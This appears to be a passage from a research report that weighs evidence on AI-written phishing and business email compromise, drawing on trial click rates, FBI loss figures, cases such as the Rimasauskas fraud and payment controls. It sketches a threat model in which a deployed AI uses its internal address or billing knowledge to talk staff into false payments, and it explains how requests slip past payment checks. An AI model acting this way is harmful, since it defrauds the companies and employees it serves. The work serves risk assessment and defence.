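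The 54 and 10 percent results can both be right because the trials tested different people in different situations. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers around university campuses by offering a $5 gift card. The volunteers gave their institution and field when they signed up and knew they would get targeted marketing emails, so an email about their own research interests was roughly what they expected. The Braunschweig employees hadn't volunteered, and the university had just told them to look out for phishing.

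The results for human-written emails allow a rough breakdown of the gap between the AI's click rates in the two trials. Skilled people got 54 percent in one trial and 24 percent in the other, which suggests that the setting accounts for a factor of about 2.2. The AI matched the human experts in the first trial but got less than half their rate in the second. This further factor of about 2.3 probably reflects the weaker models used in the second trial. The two factors multiply to give the roughly fivefold difference between 54 and 10.4 percent. If a current model can match a skilled human writer, it might get about 24 percent of forewarned university staff to click.

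That estimate depends on two small groups of human-written emails. In one group, the 24 expert emails that Heiding and colleagues sent, a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11. Of the people who received those 11 emails, 72 percent clicked, while the rate for the other 13 works out at about 38 percent. The AI may therefore have done better against human experts than the equal click rates suggest.

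Click rates in businesses also vary widely. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Weinz and colleagues in which AI-generated phishing emails sent to employees of several organizations got click rates above 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies. The median click rate in email phishing exercises was much lower, at 1.4 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a vendor's announcement that quotes the full text of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Most of those exercises presumably sent generic messages to staff who see them regularly. The rate for phone exercises, which include calls and text messages, was 2 percent.

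### What people say they would do

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much personal detail a message needs. In the study, 180 working adults in the United States each rated eight emails that GPT-4o had written using details the participants supplied about their own jobs. The emails had four levels of personalization. The first mentioned only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a shared project.

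Participants then chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. At the lowest level, 31.9 percent chose to open the link, compared with about 36 percent at the two middle levels and 43.0 percent at the highest. These are stated intentions from people who knew that every email was simulated phishing, and no link worked, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would click at work. The increase across levels is more informative than the rates.

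Personalization also reduced the intention to report. Among people who would not open the link, the share intending to report the message fell from 37 percent at the lowest level of personalization to 28 percent at the highest, while the share intending to delete it rose from 14 to 20 percent. As a share of all answers, reporting fell from about 25 to 16 percent. This matters to a company because reporting a message, unlike deleting it, can protect everyone else who received it.

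Wrong details made emails less convincing. When participants explained their judgments, a third of their comments about personal relevance were negative, often because the email mentioned a task they didn't do or a department that didn't exist. This may help explain the Braunschweig result, since a weak model given a long profile has more chances to get something wrong.

The most effective details in the survey were a coworker's name and a project, which were also the hardest for an outsider to obtain. Participants had typed in both themselves. An AI deployed inside a company might know them from its ordinary work and would be less likely than an outsider to get them wrong.

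### From a click to a password

A click gives the sender very little unless the page exploits a flaw in the browser, which would be intrusion rather than persuasion. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2025) measured what employees did after clicking. Lateral phishing is phishing from an account that is, or appears to be, inside the organization. The trial covered 9,129 employees of a large American public university, including student workers. GPT-4 and a communications professional worked from the same instructions, and each wrote one email for each of three scenarios. The researchers lightly edited the professional's emails to match the AI's in sender, subject and urgency.

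| Apparent sender | Clicked, human-written | Clicked, AI-written | Entered data, human-written | Entered data, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| A university office, about a current event | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| An unfamiliar employee, with a job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Overall, 50.3 percent of recipients opened the email, 11.5 percent clicked and 5.1 percent entered data, so about 44 percent of those who clicked also entered data. That share was about half when the email seemed to come from a supervisor and less than a quarter when it offered a job.

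GPT-4's emails worked about as well as the professional's, except for the one about a current event, where GPT-4's did clearly better. The apparent sender and the request mattered far more. Employees were about ten times as likely to enter data when the email appeared to come from their supervisor as when it appeared to come from an unfamiliar colleague with a job offer. Each scenario had its own topic, so the trial can't separate the effect of the sender from that of the request. But the 34 people who entered data and then answered a questionnaire rated the internal address as their strongest reason for trusting the email (4.8 on a five-point scale) and urgency as the weakest (3.4).

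These rates overstate how often employees would act on an outside AI's messages. An attacker would usually need to take over an employee's account before sending such an email from an internal address, and that goes beyond persuasion. An impostor using a similar-looking outside address would presumably do worse, particularly at this university, which marks all outside mail as external. An AI deployed by the company, however, can have a genuine internal address.

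Staff who handle money or computer systems did not appear much harder to deceive by email than other employees. Of 202 finance employees, 5.4 percent entered data, as did 5.0 percent of 201 employees in IT and information security. These percentages represent only 11 and 10 people, so either group could be somewhat better or worse than average.

Click and form-completion rates don't show how often employees would make a payment. An employee may enter a password out of habit, in a few seconds, on a page that looks like one they use every day. Paying an invoice or changing a supplier's bank details has visible consequences, and other people may check it. A sender who wants money also often needs a reply, which click rates don't measure. The closest evidence on requests made in conversation is the week-long experiment in which 46 percent of participants installed an app for an AI they had come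 to trust, but they were volunteers with no employer's money at stake.

### Filters, training and reports

A phishing message has to get past email filters before an employee can act on it. The university that Bethany and colleagues studied automatically detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, while another 934 evaded its filters and led to incidents, so about 5 percent of known attempts got through. AI-personalized emails may get through much more often. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against Braunschweig's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949. But filters also use the sender's history and patterns across messages, and Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew what to look for could have identified their campaign from the sender names alone.

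AI can also screen incoming mail for the defender. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It identified about 97 percent of the phishing emails, including all 51 AI-written ones from their trial, of which GPT-4o caught only 15 percent. Claude raised no false alarms, but the set contained only 18 legitimate emails, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would be a serious problem, because the American university delivered 30 million emails in 90 days, and the filter would have held back about 300,000 legitimate ones.

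The evidence on staff training is mixed. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies in which training worked and three in which it had a limited effect, including *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho and colleagues (2025). At Braunschweig, password-reset exercises in 2024 had click rates of 5.3 percent for scientific staff and 7.0 percent for others, while a similar email in the later trial had a rate of 4.1 percent. Employees may have learned to recognize that kind of message, but Czybik and colleagues note that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop. Any such learning gave limited protection against a new kind of message, since the AI-personalized emails still had a click rate of 10 percent.

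The American university required its staff to take an annual course, sent them weekly descriptions of current scams and ran monthly exercises. Anyone who entered data in an exercise had to take further training. One recipient in twenty still entered data. There was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the training helped. Some of those who entered data said they had looked at the sender's address or checked the text for typing errors. These checks work against clumsy fraud, but AI-written text has few errors.

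Training may do more to increase reports than to reduce clicks. DomainTools, a security company, draws this conclusion from Verizon's 2025 report, in which teaching employees to report phishing appeared to help while click rates remained a concern. According to Bethany and colleagues, a 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues with more than 14,000 participants at one company found that employees can collectively detect phishing. A company can tolerate many employees who would click if a few others report the message quickly and someone acts on their reports.

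### What a message and a click cost

The AI-written emails in the Braunschweig study cost about three cents each. For 4,010 people, Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and estimated that renting a graphics card for 50 hours would cost about $100. At a 10 percent click rate, that is about 30 cents per click. Writing an email by hand took seven minutes per person. At $34.55 an hour, the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use, each hand-written email cost about $4. People clicked on the hand-written emails more often, but each click still cost about $17, more than 50 times as much as a click on an AI-written one.

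Cheap clicks are profitable only if enough of them lead to money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often they do, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate shopping and service websites become customers, which range from 0.6 to 7.9 percent by industry. They assumed that each success brings in $136 and that the AI system costs $16,120 to develop. Under those assumptions, an AI campaign breaks even at 2,832 targets with the highest rate and 45,860 with the lowest.

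But they also assumed that 54 percent of targets click. If only 10 percent click and everything else stays the same, the break-even point rises to about 16,000 targets at the highest rate, and at the lowest rate the sender loses a little on every message. Cheap messages therefore don't guarantee a profit when the sums are small, but a false company payment can be far larger than $136, which would greatly change the calculation.

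At least one field study has estimated the missing step. Oest and colleagues, cited by Bethany and colleagues, tracked real phishing campaigns from launch to account theft. They found that at least 7.4 percent of visitors to the phishing pages gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. That is close to the top of the range Heiding and colleagues assumed, but the victims were presumably mostly consumers, and the study predates the wide use of language models.

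Verizon analyzed more than 22,000 data breaches, most of them from late 2024 to late 2025. Attackers got in through phishing in 16 percent of them, the same share as the year before, even though attackers were known to be using generative AI to gain initial access. If AI-written messages had already made phishing much more successful, that share might have risen. Another 6 percent of breaches involved pretexting, in which the attacker builds trust with an invented story, often by voice.

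This is only weak evidence that AI has made little difference. Phishing could have grown in absolute terms while its share stayed flat, because attacks through software flaws rose to 31 percent of breaches. Verizon also defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data, so its figures exclude cases where a clerk pays a false invoice without revealing any data. We also can't calculate a success rate from these figures, because they don't count failed attempts.

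### Repeated attempts

A sender who fails with one employee can try the next. Without its term for alarms, Lohn and Jackson's formula gives the chance that at least one of *n* recipients clicks, if each does so independently with probability *p*:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each of 20 recipients has a 10 percent chance of clicking, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The chance of at least one click is about 88 percent, and seven recipients are enough to make a click more likely than not. At the 5.1 percent rate for entering data, the chance that at least one of 20 messages succeeds is about 65 percent. At the 1.4 percent median for ordinary exercises, it is about 25 percent.

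Employees of the same company do not react independently, because they share the same training, the same email filter and often the same habits. Suppose that each employee has a 19 percent chance of clicking in half of all companies and a 1 percent chance in the other half. The average is still 10 percent. But the chance that at least one of 20 recipients clicks is about 99 percent in the first group and 18 percent in the second, which averages to about 58 percent. It would be 88 percent if recipients were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of clicking. If all 20 would react identically, the chance is 10 percent, the same as for a single message.

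The same reasoning applies to an email filter, because one filter checks everyone's mail. If it catches one of 20 similar messages, it will probably catch them all. Writing to the same person again also raises the chance of success less than the formula implies, because someone who ignored one request is more likely than average to ignore the next.

Early reporting lowers the chance further. Suppose that employees read the messages one after another, that each reports with probability *r*, and that the first report ends the campaign. The chance of a click before any report is

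**p ÷ (p + r) × [1 − (1 − p − r)^n]**

With a click rate (*p*) of 10 percent and a reporting rate (*r*) of 5 percent, 20 messages succeed about 64 percent of the time. Sending more messages cannot raise the chance above *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*), or 67 percent, because somebody eventually reports one. At the same click rate, if people reported as often as the survey participants said they would, the chance would be about 29 percent at the lowest level of personalization (*r* = 25 percent) and 38 percent at the highest (*r* = 16 percent). People probably report less often than they say they would.

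This model assumes that a report can't undo an earlier success. Lohn and Jackson's formula instead assumes that any alarm makes the whole campaign fail. With 10 percent of recipients clicking and 5 percent raising an alarm, their formula gives a 20-message campaign about a 31 percent chance of success. Which assumption fits better depends on what the sender wants. A company can reset a stolen password within minutes of a late report, but it may not get a payment back. Timing also matters, because if all 20 messages arrive together, several people may act before the security team has read the first report.

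Twenty recipients is also a high estimate when the aim is a payment. A company may have thousands of employees who can click on a link, but perhaps three who can change a supplier's bank details. If each of those three independently has a 10 percent chance of complying, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance, it is about 14 percent. The 10 and 5 percent rates come from requests to click or fill in a form, and a clerk would probably agree to change bank details less often.

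## How false payment requests work and how much they take

Phishing trials count the people who act on a message, but no money changes hands. Fraud statistics record the money lost, but seldom how many requests criminals sent to get it. Most of these statistics concern business email compromise (BEC), in which impostors trick people into making payments. People and companies, mostly American, reported about $3 billion of BEC losses to the FBI for 2025. Some of that was company money lost through written messages alone. The rest was lost in frauds that also involved hijacked mailboxes or phone calls, or was taken from people buying houses.

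### Four kinds of false request

Each of the main forms of BEC gets around a different step in the payment process.

| Form | What the sender asks for | Step it gets around | What it usually takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False executive request | An urgent transfer | Purchase order and matching, which the supposed executive waives | A message |
| False supplier invoice | Payment for something the company never bought | Confirmation that someone ordered and received it | A message |
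| Changed bank details | Payment of a real debt into a new account | Control of the supplier master file | Often a hijacked mailbox |
| Diverted payroll | An employee's salary, paid into a new account | Control of the payroll record | A message |

A false executive request exploits management override. If a senior person appears to have waived the purchase order, software has nothing to compare the payment with, and the decision may fall to one employee. In October 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, published its investigation of nine that had lost money to BEC. *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* (Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues) says some of the criminals faked an executive's address and wrote to finance staff. The recipients were typically mid-level employees who rarely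 dealt with that executive and would not normally have handled the kind of deal described. The emails stressed urgency and secrecy, and referred the employee to a supposed outside lawyer for payment instructions.

Secrecy helps the sender because it discourages the employee from asking a colleague. The lawyer's contact details led to an accomplice, so even in this form of the fraud, some exchanges may have moved from text to phone.

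Sending a false supplier invoice doesn't require access to anyone's mailbox. The three-way match should stop a false invoice for goods, because the warehouse has no record of their arrival. A software subscription leaves no such record, so a manager's confirmation may be enough to get the invoice paid.

Changing a supplier's bank details is harder from outside, because the sender has to know who owes money to whom. In the SEC's cases, criminals broke into suppliers' email accounts and joined genuine correspondence about orders and invoices. They then asked purchasing staff to change the bank details. The purchasing staff passed the request to the accounting staff who kept the supplier records, so it reached them from a colleague they had reason to trust. The FDIC OIG's *Foreign national sentenced to prison for million-dollar business email scheme* describes a fraud that redirected more than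 $1 million and began in a similar way, with accomplices gaining access to the emails between two companies.

This kind of fraud relies on a break-in as well as persuasion. The break-in gives the fraudster knowledge of real invoices and an address the customer trusts. An AI that a supplier had deployed to handle its billing would already have both.

To divert an employee's salary, an attacker only needs to message the people who keep employees' bank details. The amounts are probably small, since most employees notice quickly when their salary doesn't arrive.

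Criminals evidently prefer to get a reply before they mention money. Microsoft (2026) reviewed email threats from April to June and found that 87 to 92 percent of opening BEC messages each month were generic attempts to start a conversation, while only 3 to 8 percent asked for a specific transaction or document. By June, payroll changes made up 2.3 percent of BEC attacks and invoice payments less than 0.4 percent. The preference for getting a reply first may favour AI, because its advantage over people is clearest in conversation and it can keep up many conversations at once.

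Automation already makes it easy to send a first message to many companies. On June 1, 2026, one sender reached more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organizations in under three hours. Some messages appeared to come from sales executives and asked for lists of unpaid customer bills. Others appeared to come from the head of the company and asked for a change to salary payments. Neither contained a link or an attachment, so the sender depended entirely on replies. The campaign averaged about 1.6 recipients per organization, which fits Lohn and Jackson's result that a sender does better with a few attempts at each of many companies than with many attempts at one. The methods Microsoft describes are ordinary scripting, which a criminal could use without any AI.

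### What the FBI's $3 billion includes

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, is the largest public record of losses from business email compromise (BEC). Victims file reports online with IC3, the Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Mean per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | $129,000 |
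| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 |

Losses fell from 2023 to 2024, then rose by 10 percent in 2025, to 3 percent above their 2023 level. This trend is hard to connect to AI without knowing how many requests criminals sent. The mean loss per complaint fell in both years, because losses shrank faster than complaints in 2024 and complaints grew faster than losses in 2025.

Business email compromise (BEC) accounted for about 2.5 percent of all complaints the FBI recorded in 2025 but nearly 15 percent of losses, second only to investment fraud. The mean BEC loss was about six times the mean for all complaints, which was $20,699. In most cases, the victim paid by bank transfer.

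The FBI's category is much wider than text-only persuasion of a company. It covers fraud through "computer intrusion techniques" as well as social engineering, and it includes compromised phone numbers and virtual meeting applications as well as email. The total can therefore include money taken by criminals who stole a supplier's password or followed an email with a call in a cloned voice.

The definition also covers individuals. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was about to close on a property sent more than $1.3 million after receiving an email with false payment instructions, apparently from the title company. The next month, a city government in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to the same fraudulent account. The FBI treated both cases as BEC. In August, other home buyers sent more than $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their lawyers. Home buyers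 have no payables department or second approver, so their losses are little evidence of how much a company would release.

The published totals do not show what share of BEC losses came from companies deceived by text alone, because the FBI does not divide the losses by method or separate companies from households. Complainants' ages do little to distinguish companies from households. People aged 60 and over filed 4,566 BEC complaints, with losses of $568 million, but the FBI notes that they may have been reporting for a business or for themselves.

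Other losses are missing from the total. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*, the figures cover only the incidents people report, and an unknown number of victims never do. A company may want to avoid publicity, or may think a small loss isn't worth a complaint. Some victims don't yet know they have been defrauded. Many of the companies in the SEC's investigation found out only when a bank, the police or an unpaid supplier told them.

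Excluding losses that involved intrusions, calls or home buyers would lower the $3 billion total, while including unreported losses and victims in other countries would raise it. The total is evidence that false payment requests take billions of dollars a year, mostly from people who believed what they read or heard, but it is too coarse to show how much writing achieves by itself.

### Complaints that mention AI

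Of the business email compromise (BEC) complaints made in 2025, 135 mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million. They accounted for about 0.5 percent of BEC complaints and 1 percent of losses. The mean loss per complaint was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole.

The FBI's count of 135 is probably far below the number of frauds in which criminals used AI. The FBI applies its "AI related" label to complaints that refer to AI, so the count depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. A clerk who has paid a false invoice usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the email. If AI had written only one in twenty of the messages behind the 2025 complaints, the correct count would be about 1,240, nine times the FBI's figure.

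Six percent of investment fraud complaints mention AI, about eleven times the share for BEC. Victims of investment fraud often see AI-generated videos of celebrities, which are easier to recognize as AI-generated afterwards than a well-written email. Even so, the FBI thinks many of these victims do not realize how far AI may be involved.

Some AI-related complaints are also missing from the breakdown by crime. The FBI counts 22,364 in all, but its figures for individual crime types add up to about 13,500. Some of the remaining 8,900 may concern BEC.

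The label can also be too broad. A complaint qualifies if it mentions AI, even if the victim had no evidence that AI was used, and the FBI's description of AI in BEC covers cloned voices as well as written messages. So the 135 cases are not a sample of frauds that used AI-written text.

For the same reason, the higher mean is weak evidence that AI makes each fraud more lucrative. Companies may investigate large losses more thoroughly and so be more likely to find signs of AI. A cloned voice is also easier to notice than generated text, and criminals may save it for large requests. With only 135 complaints, a single loss of about $13.8 million would account for the entire difference from the ordinary BEC mean.

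### The invoice campaign of August 2026

Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails in one campaign between August 3 and 5 that asked companies to pay a bill of nearly $50,000. The sender posed as the chief executive or another senior manager of the recipient's company and told the accounts payable department to pay. About 88 percent of the emails went to users in the United States.

Each email included a false invoice for an annual subscription from ServiceNow, a business-software company, and an invented exchange about the purchase between the executive and ServiceNow's president. The campaign combined two forms of BEC, since the apparent executive gave approval and the invoice gave the clerk a document to process. Because the supposed purchase was software, nobody could check whether a delivery had arrived.

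Microsoft found no evidence that the sender had broken into ServiceNow or the other organizations named in the emails. The sender had registered look-alike internet domains a few days earlier. On Microsoft's account, then, the sender tried to get money through written messages alone.

The code behind the emails' layout suggests that AI helped create them. It contained long explanatory comments, labelled sections and a very uniform structure, which are all common in AI-generated code. Microsoft cautions that these signs do not establish how much of the content AI produced. The signs also relate mainly to the template. The story and invoice numbers stayed largely the same from one company to the next, while the names changed, and ordinary software can fill in names. The sender may have used AI once, to build the template, rather than to write a million different emails.

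The invented exchange also contradicted itself about who would send the invoice to the payables department, and the supposedly forwarded messages lacked the details that real forwarded emails contain. A current model could probably have avoided these mistakes by writing each email separately and checking it.

Microsoft does not report how many companies paid, so we can learn little from the campaign about how well the method works. If one email in 100 had led to a payment, the sender would have received about 10,000 payments totaling $500 million. At one in 10,000, the sender would have received 100 payments totaling $5 million, and at one in a million, a single payment of $50,000.

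The highest of these rates is hard to believe, because three days of email would have produced ten thousand payments, equal to 40 percent of all the BEC complaints the FBI received in 2025. The lowest is quite possible, and even at that rate the sender might have made money. Each AI-personalized email cost three cents in the Braunschweig trial, so a million emails would cost about $30,000, and filling in a template costs less. One successful payment could cover that, before the sender paid the people who provided the bank accounts.

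Microsoft's data for the preceding months allow a very rough estimate of how often BEC attempts lead to a reported loss. Microsoft detected 3.4 million BEC attacks in May and 3.9 million in June, which it describes as typical of the past year. (April was unusual, with nearly 9 million, apparently because of a few very large campaigns.) Four million attempts a month would be 48 million a year, or about 1,900 for every BEC complaint to the FBI, and the reported loss would average about $63 per attempt.

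This ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Microsoft counts attacks on its own customers around the world, while the FBI receives complaints mostly from Americans, regardless of their email provider. Frauds that begin with a hijacked mailbox add to the complaints but may never appear among the attacks Microsoft detects. Filters also stop many messages before anyone reads them, so the rate among people who read a request would be higher.

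The same ratio would give about 500 payments and $25 million for the August campaign. The actual figures were probably lower, because all the emails followed one template and a filter that had learned to recognize it could block later copies. Microsoft can also remove messages from mailboxes after delivery.

### The largest known losses

Court papers and company filings show how much a false request can obtain from a large company. Because they are more detailed than complaint statistics, they sometimes also show what the messages achieved and what else the fraud required.

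In the largest of these cases, Facebook and Google sent more than $120 million between about 2013 and 2015 to bank accounts controlled by Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian who pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019) describes the scheme, and *Scammer Gets Five Years for $120 Million Theft From Facebook and Google* (Bloomberg) names the victims.

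Both companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with an Asian hardware manufacturer. They received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff, telling them to send what they owed to accounts in Latvia and Cyprus. The debts were for genuine goods and services, so a three-way match would have found nothing wrong. Prosecutors say the emails came from accounts designed to look like the manufacturer's, and they mention no break-in in their summary, so the messages alone seem to have persuaded the companies to pay.

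Receiving the money took more than messages. Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it. When the transfers arrived, he quickly moved them through accounts in several other countries. He also arranged for banks to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters, some with false corporate stamps, to explain the large sums. An AI that could only write would have needed a person, or an existing company, to do most of this. The case therefore suggests that text can get a company to send a large sum, but that an AI acting alone could collect much less.

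The nine companies in the SEC's investigation lost nearly $100 million in total and never recovered most of it. Each lost at least $1 million, and one lost more than $45 million. A summary on Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, gives an example of each method. One company made 14 transfers over several weeks at the request of someone posing as an executive, until a foreign bank noticed the fraud. Another paid eight invoices over several months after receiving false bank details for a supplier, and learned of the fraud when the real supplier complained.

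In the false-executive cases, the criminals seem to have relied mainly on text, though conversations with the supposed lawyer may have been an exception. In the supplier cases, criminals had first broken into a mailbox, so those losses do not show what an outsider could obtain by writing alone. All nine companies were publicly listed and legally required to maintain accounting controls. According to Downes and colleagues, the SEC found that the frauds often succeeded because employees did not understand those controls or did not follow them.

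A more recent loss is less informative about method. Orion S.A. (2024), which produces carbon black for tyres and other uses, told investors in August 2024 that a criminal scheme had targeted one of its employees, leading to several fraudulent transfers and an expected charge of about $60 million. Orion's accounts, as reproduced by Equibles, record the loss as $60.7 million, more than half of that quarter's gross profit. The company later recovered about $7 million.

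Orion did not believe that anyone had gained unauthorized access to its systems, according to the European Rubber Journal's *Orion reports $60m loss in 'multiple fraud wire transfers'* (2024). That makes deception the likely cause, but the criminals may have used email, phone calls or video. A spokesperson declined to give The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a detailed explanation. The $60 million loss is good evidence of how much a company can lose when one employee is deceived, but it cannot be attributed to text alone.

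These frauds took money through repeated payments, so none of them needed approval for one enormous payment. Orion's money left in several transfers, the false executive obtained 14, and Rimasauskas's scheme ran for about two years. Once an employee had accepted a false identity or account number, later payments required little or no further persuasion. A changed bank account therefore resembles continuing spending authority, because its value depends on how long it lasts before somebody notices.

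### Typical losses and average losses

A few very large losses can pull the mean far above what most victims lose. The SEC's nine companies lost a mean of about $11 million, but two of them accounted for more than $75 million of the total. The other seven lost less than $25 million combined, an average of under $3.6 million each.

The FBI's figures show signs of the same pattern. The 1,250 BEC complainants in their twenties reported a mean loss of about $37,000, while the 73 who were under 20 reported about $207,000. Teenagers are unlikely to control larger payments than people in their twenties, so one or two very large losses, or a few wrongly entered ages, probably explain the difference.

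The median, the loss that half of victims exceed, would describe a typical case better. Its relation to the mean depends on how unequal the losses are. Analysts often describe such sums with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. In that case:

**mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the losses, so a larger σ means more unequal losses. Suppose the median loss is $50,000, roughly the amount the August campaign requested. This assumption is for illustration, since criminals may ask for more or less than victims typically lose. With that median, a mean of $123,000 requires a σ of about 1.34. One victim in four would lose more than the mean. The largest 10 percent of losses would make up about half of the total, and the largest 1 percent, each above about $1.1 million, would make up 16 percent.

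If the median were $25,000, losses would have to be more unequal to produce the same mean, and the largest tenth of losses would account for almost 70 percent of the total. In either case, multiplying the mean by the number of victims gives total losses, but the mean is a poor prediction of what one successful request will bring.

Known large losses help test these assumptions. With a median of $50,000 and 24,768 complaints a year, the lognormal curve predicts about one loss above $10 million each year, but a $60 million loss only about once in 600 years. With a median of $25,000, it predicts a $60 million loss about once in six years. Since Orion lost that much in 2024, either the typical loss is well below $50,000 or very large losses are more common than the curve implies. Repeated payments could make very large losses more common, because a company that has accepted a false account may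 keep paying into it for months.

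## What blocks a false payment and what is recovered

After an employee accepts a false request, the company and its bank usually have several more chances to stop the payment, and they sometimes get the money back. Better writing helps the sender most where a person decides whether a request looks right, and least where someone checks a fact the sender can't change, such as the name on a bank account.

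The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) shows how widely companies use each control against BEC, based on responses from 465 corporate treasury professionals in January 2026.

| Control | Organizations using it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
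| Training staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |
| Callback to a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Ban on starting payments because of an email | 91% | 53% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |

These ratings are opinions, and nobody measured losses with and without each control. Nearly every organization had most of the controls, yet among those that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 48 percent of organizations with revenue under $1 billion and 66 percent of larger ones lost money. Forged checks account for some of those losses, so the percentages don't show how often BEC succeeds.

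The Association for Financial Professionals puts the success rate of false payment requests at 20 percent. That is far higher than the roughly one FBI complaint for every 1,900 business email compromise attempts Microsoft detected. But treasury staff can count only the attempts they hear about, and most false requests presumably fail before reaching them. The 20 percent may therefore be closer to the chance that a request passes the remaining checks than to a success rate per message.

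### Mail filters and callbacks

A mail filter checks the sender's address and history, any links and attachments, and patterns repeated across messages. AI-written text can avoid the errors and repeated phrases of older scams, which may be why Braunschweig's filter missed nearly all of the personalized emails. But a newly registered domain has no history of genuine mail, however well the email is written. Criminals can get that history by hijacking a real mailbox, which is intrusion. In the treasury survey, 39 percent of organizations had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted.

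Criminals can also avoid the filter by phoning, which an AI limited to text can't do. Hurley (2026), in the trade publication IT Brew, reports that an incident-response director at the cyber insurer Coalition saw criminals using phone calls this way in the company's claims from 2025.

In callback verification, a persuasive message no longer helps the sender once the employee reaches the real supplier, who will deny having sent it. The sender's best chance is to persuade the employee to skip the call or to use contact details from the message.

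At one company in the treasury survey, payables staff called the number in a fraudulent email to confirm new bank details. The company avoided a loss only by luck, because its system failed to save the new details and a later wire transfer bounced. An AI limited to text could not answer such a call, so it would have to recruit a person to do so or get the employee to accept a written reply instead.

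Staff may not always follow a callback policy. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 750 American finance workers by Yooz, a payables software vendor. Forty-nine percent said they had approved or almost approved an unusual request without extra verification because it seemed to come from a trusted source. This is weak evidence because Yooz sells a remedy and "almost approved" could include cases where the controls worked.

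### Second approvers and payee names

A second approver checks whether a payment is authorized and looks reasonable. Two approvals protect a company well if each approver checks different evidence, but often both read the same documents. Another company in the treasury survey received false invoices from a fraudster who had taken over a supplier's mailbox, and the invoices passed every normal approval step.

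Baltimore's city government lost money in a similar way in early 2025. According to CBS News, an impostor posed as an employee of a city supplier and gave a personal email address. A payables employee approved the new contact without checking with the supplier, a step city policy did not require at the time. The approval gave the impostor access to the supplier's account in the city's payment system. Two more employees later approved a change of bank details, and the city sent about $1.5 million to the wrong bank account.

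After the first employee mistakenly approved the contact, the request looked more credible to the other two, so their approvals added little protection. The chance of passing all three checks was probably close to the chance of passing the first.

A payee-name check compares the name on the receiving account with the name of the company owed the money. Rewriting an email can't change the account holder's name, but it can affect what staff do about a mismatch. *Before Portland lost $1.4 million in cyber breach* (Ellis, 2022) describes a payment that Portland, Oregon, meant to send to a housing nonprofit. The city treasurer noticed that the names didn't match and asked the housing bureau to make sure it had spoken to someone it knew at the nonprofit. Two officials confirmed the details, and she released the money.

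The confirmation had come from the impostor, who emailed a housing official that day posing as the nonprofit's treasury manager. The name check worked, but officials responded to its warning by asking the wrong person. Portland's loss isn't a clean example of persuasion alone, because the criminals had also taken over a housing employee's mailbox.

A fraudster can avoid a name mismatch by opening an account in the right name, as Rimasauskas did in the Facebook and Google fraud. But that takes registration papers and a bank willing to accept them, so it is much harder than writing another email.

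### What banks and fraud software notice

Banks look at accounts, amounts and past transactions. They usually don't see the message that led to a payment, so its persuasiveness has no direct effect on their monitoring. It can still help a false payment through if the bank asks the company to confirm a suspicious transfer, because an employee who believes the message will confirm it.

In Baltimore, the impostor's bank called the city's bank about possible fraud, and the city's bank then contacted the finance department, according to Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025). Both payments had already gone out. The city retrieved the second, of about $721,000, but had not recovered the first, of about $803,000, which it had sent 17 days earlier.

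American banks now have to do more of this monitoring. New fraud-monitoring rules from Nacha, which governs the ACH network for routine electronic payments between US bank accounts, took effect in March 2026 for large participants and in June for the rest. The rules cover the receiving bank as well as the sending bank, and the receiving bank can see when a new or quiet account suddenly takes in a large sum. It is too early to know how much fraud the rules will stop.

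Companies can also use AI to look for suspicious payments. PYMNTS's *AI Fights Back*, published in October 2026, reports a survey of 150 American finance executives. Fifty-seven percent of their companies used no AI tools to detect fraud in supplier payments. Nearly 60 percent of those using at least three tools said they stopped at least 90 percent of attempts before losing money, almost twice the share among companies without such tools. However, companies can't count the attempts they missed, and companies using several tools may also have stronger controls in general.

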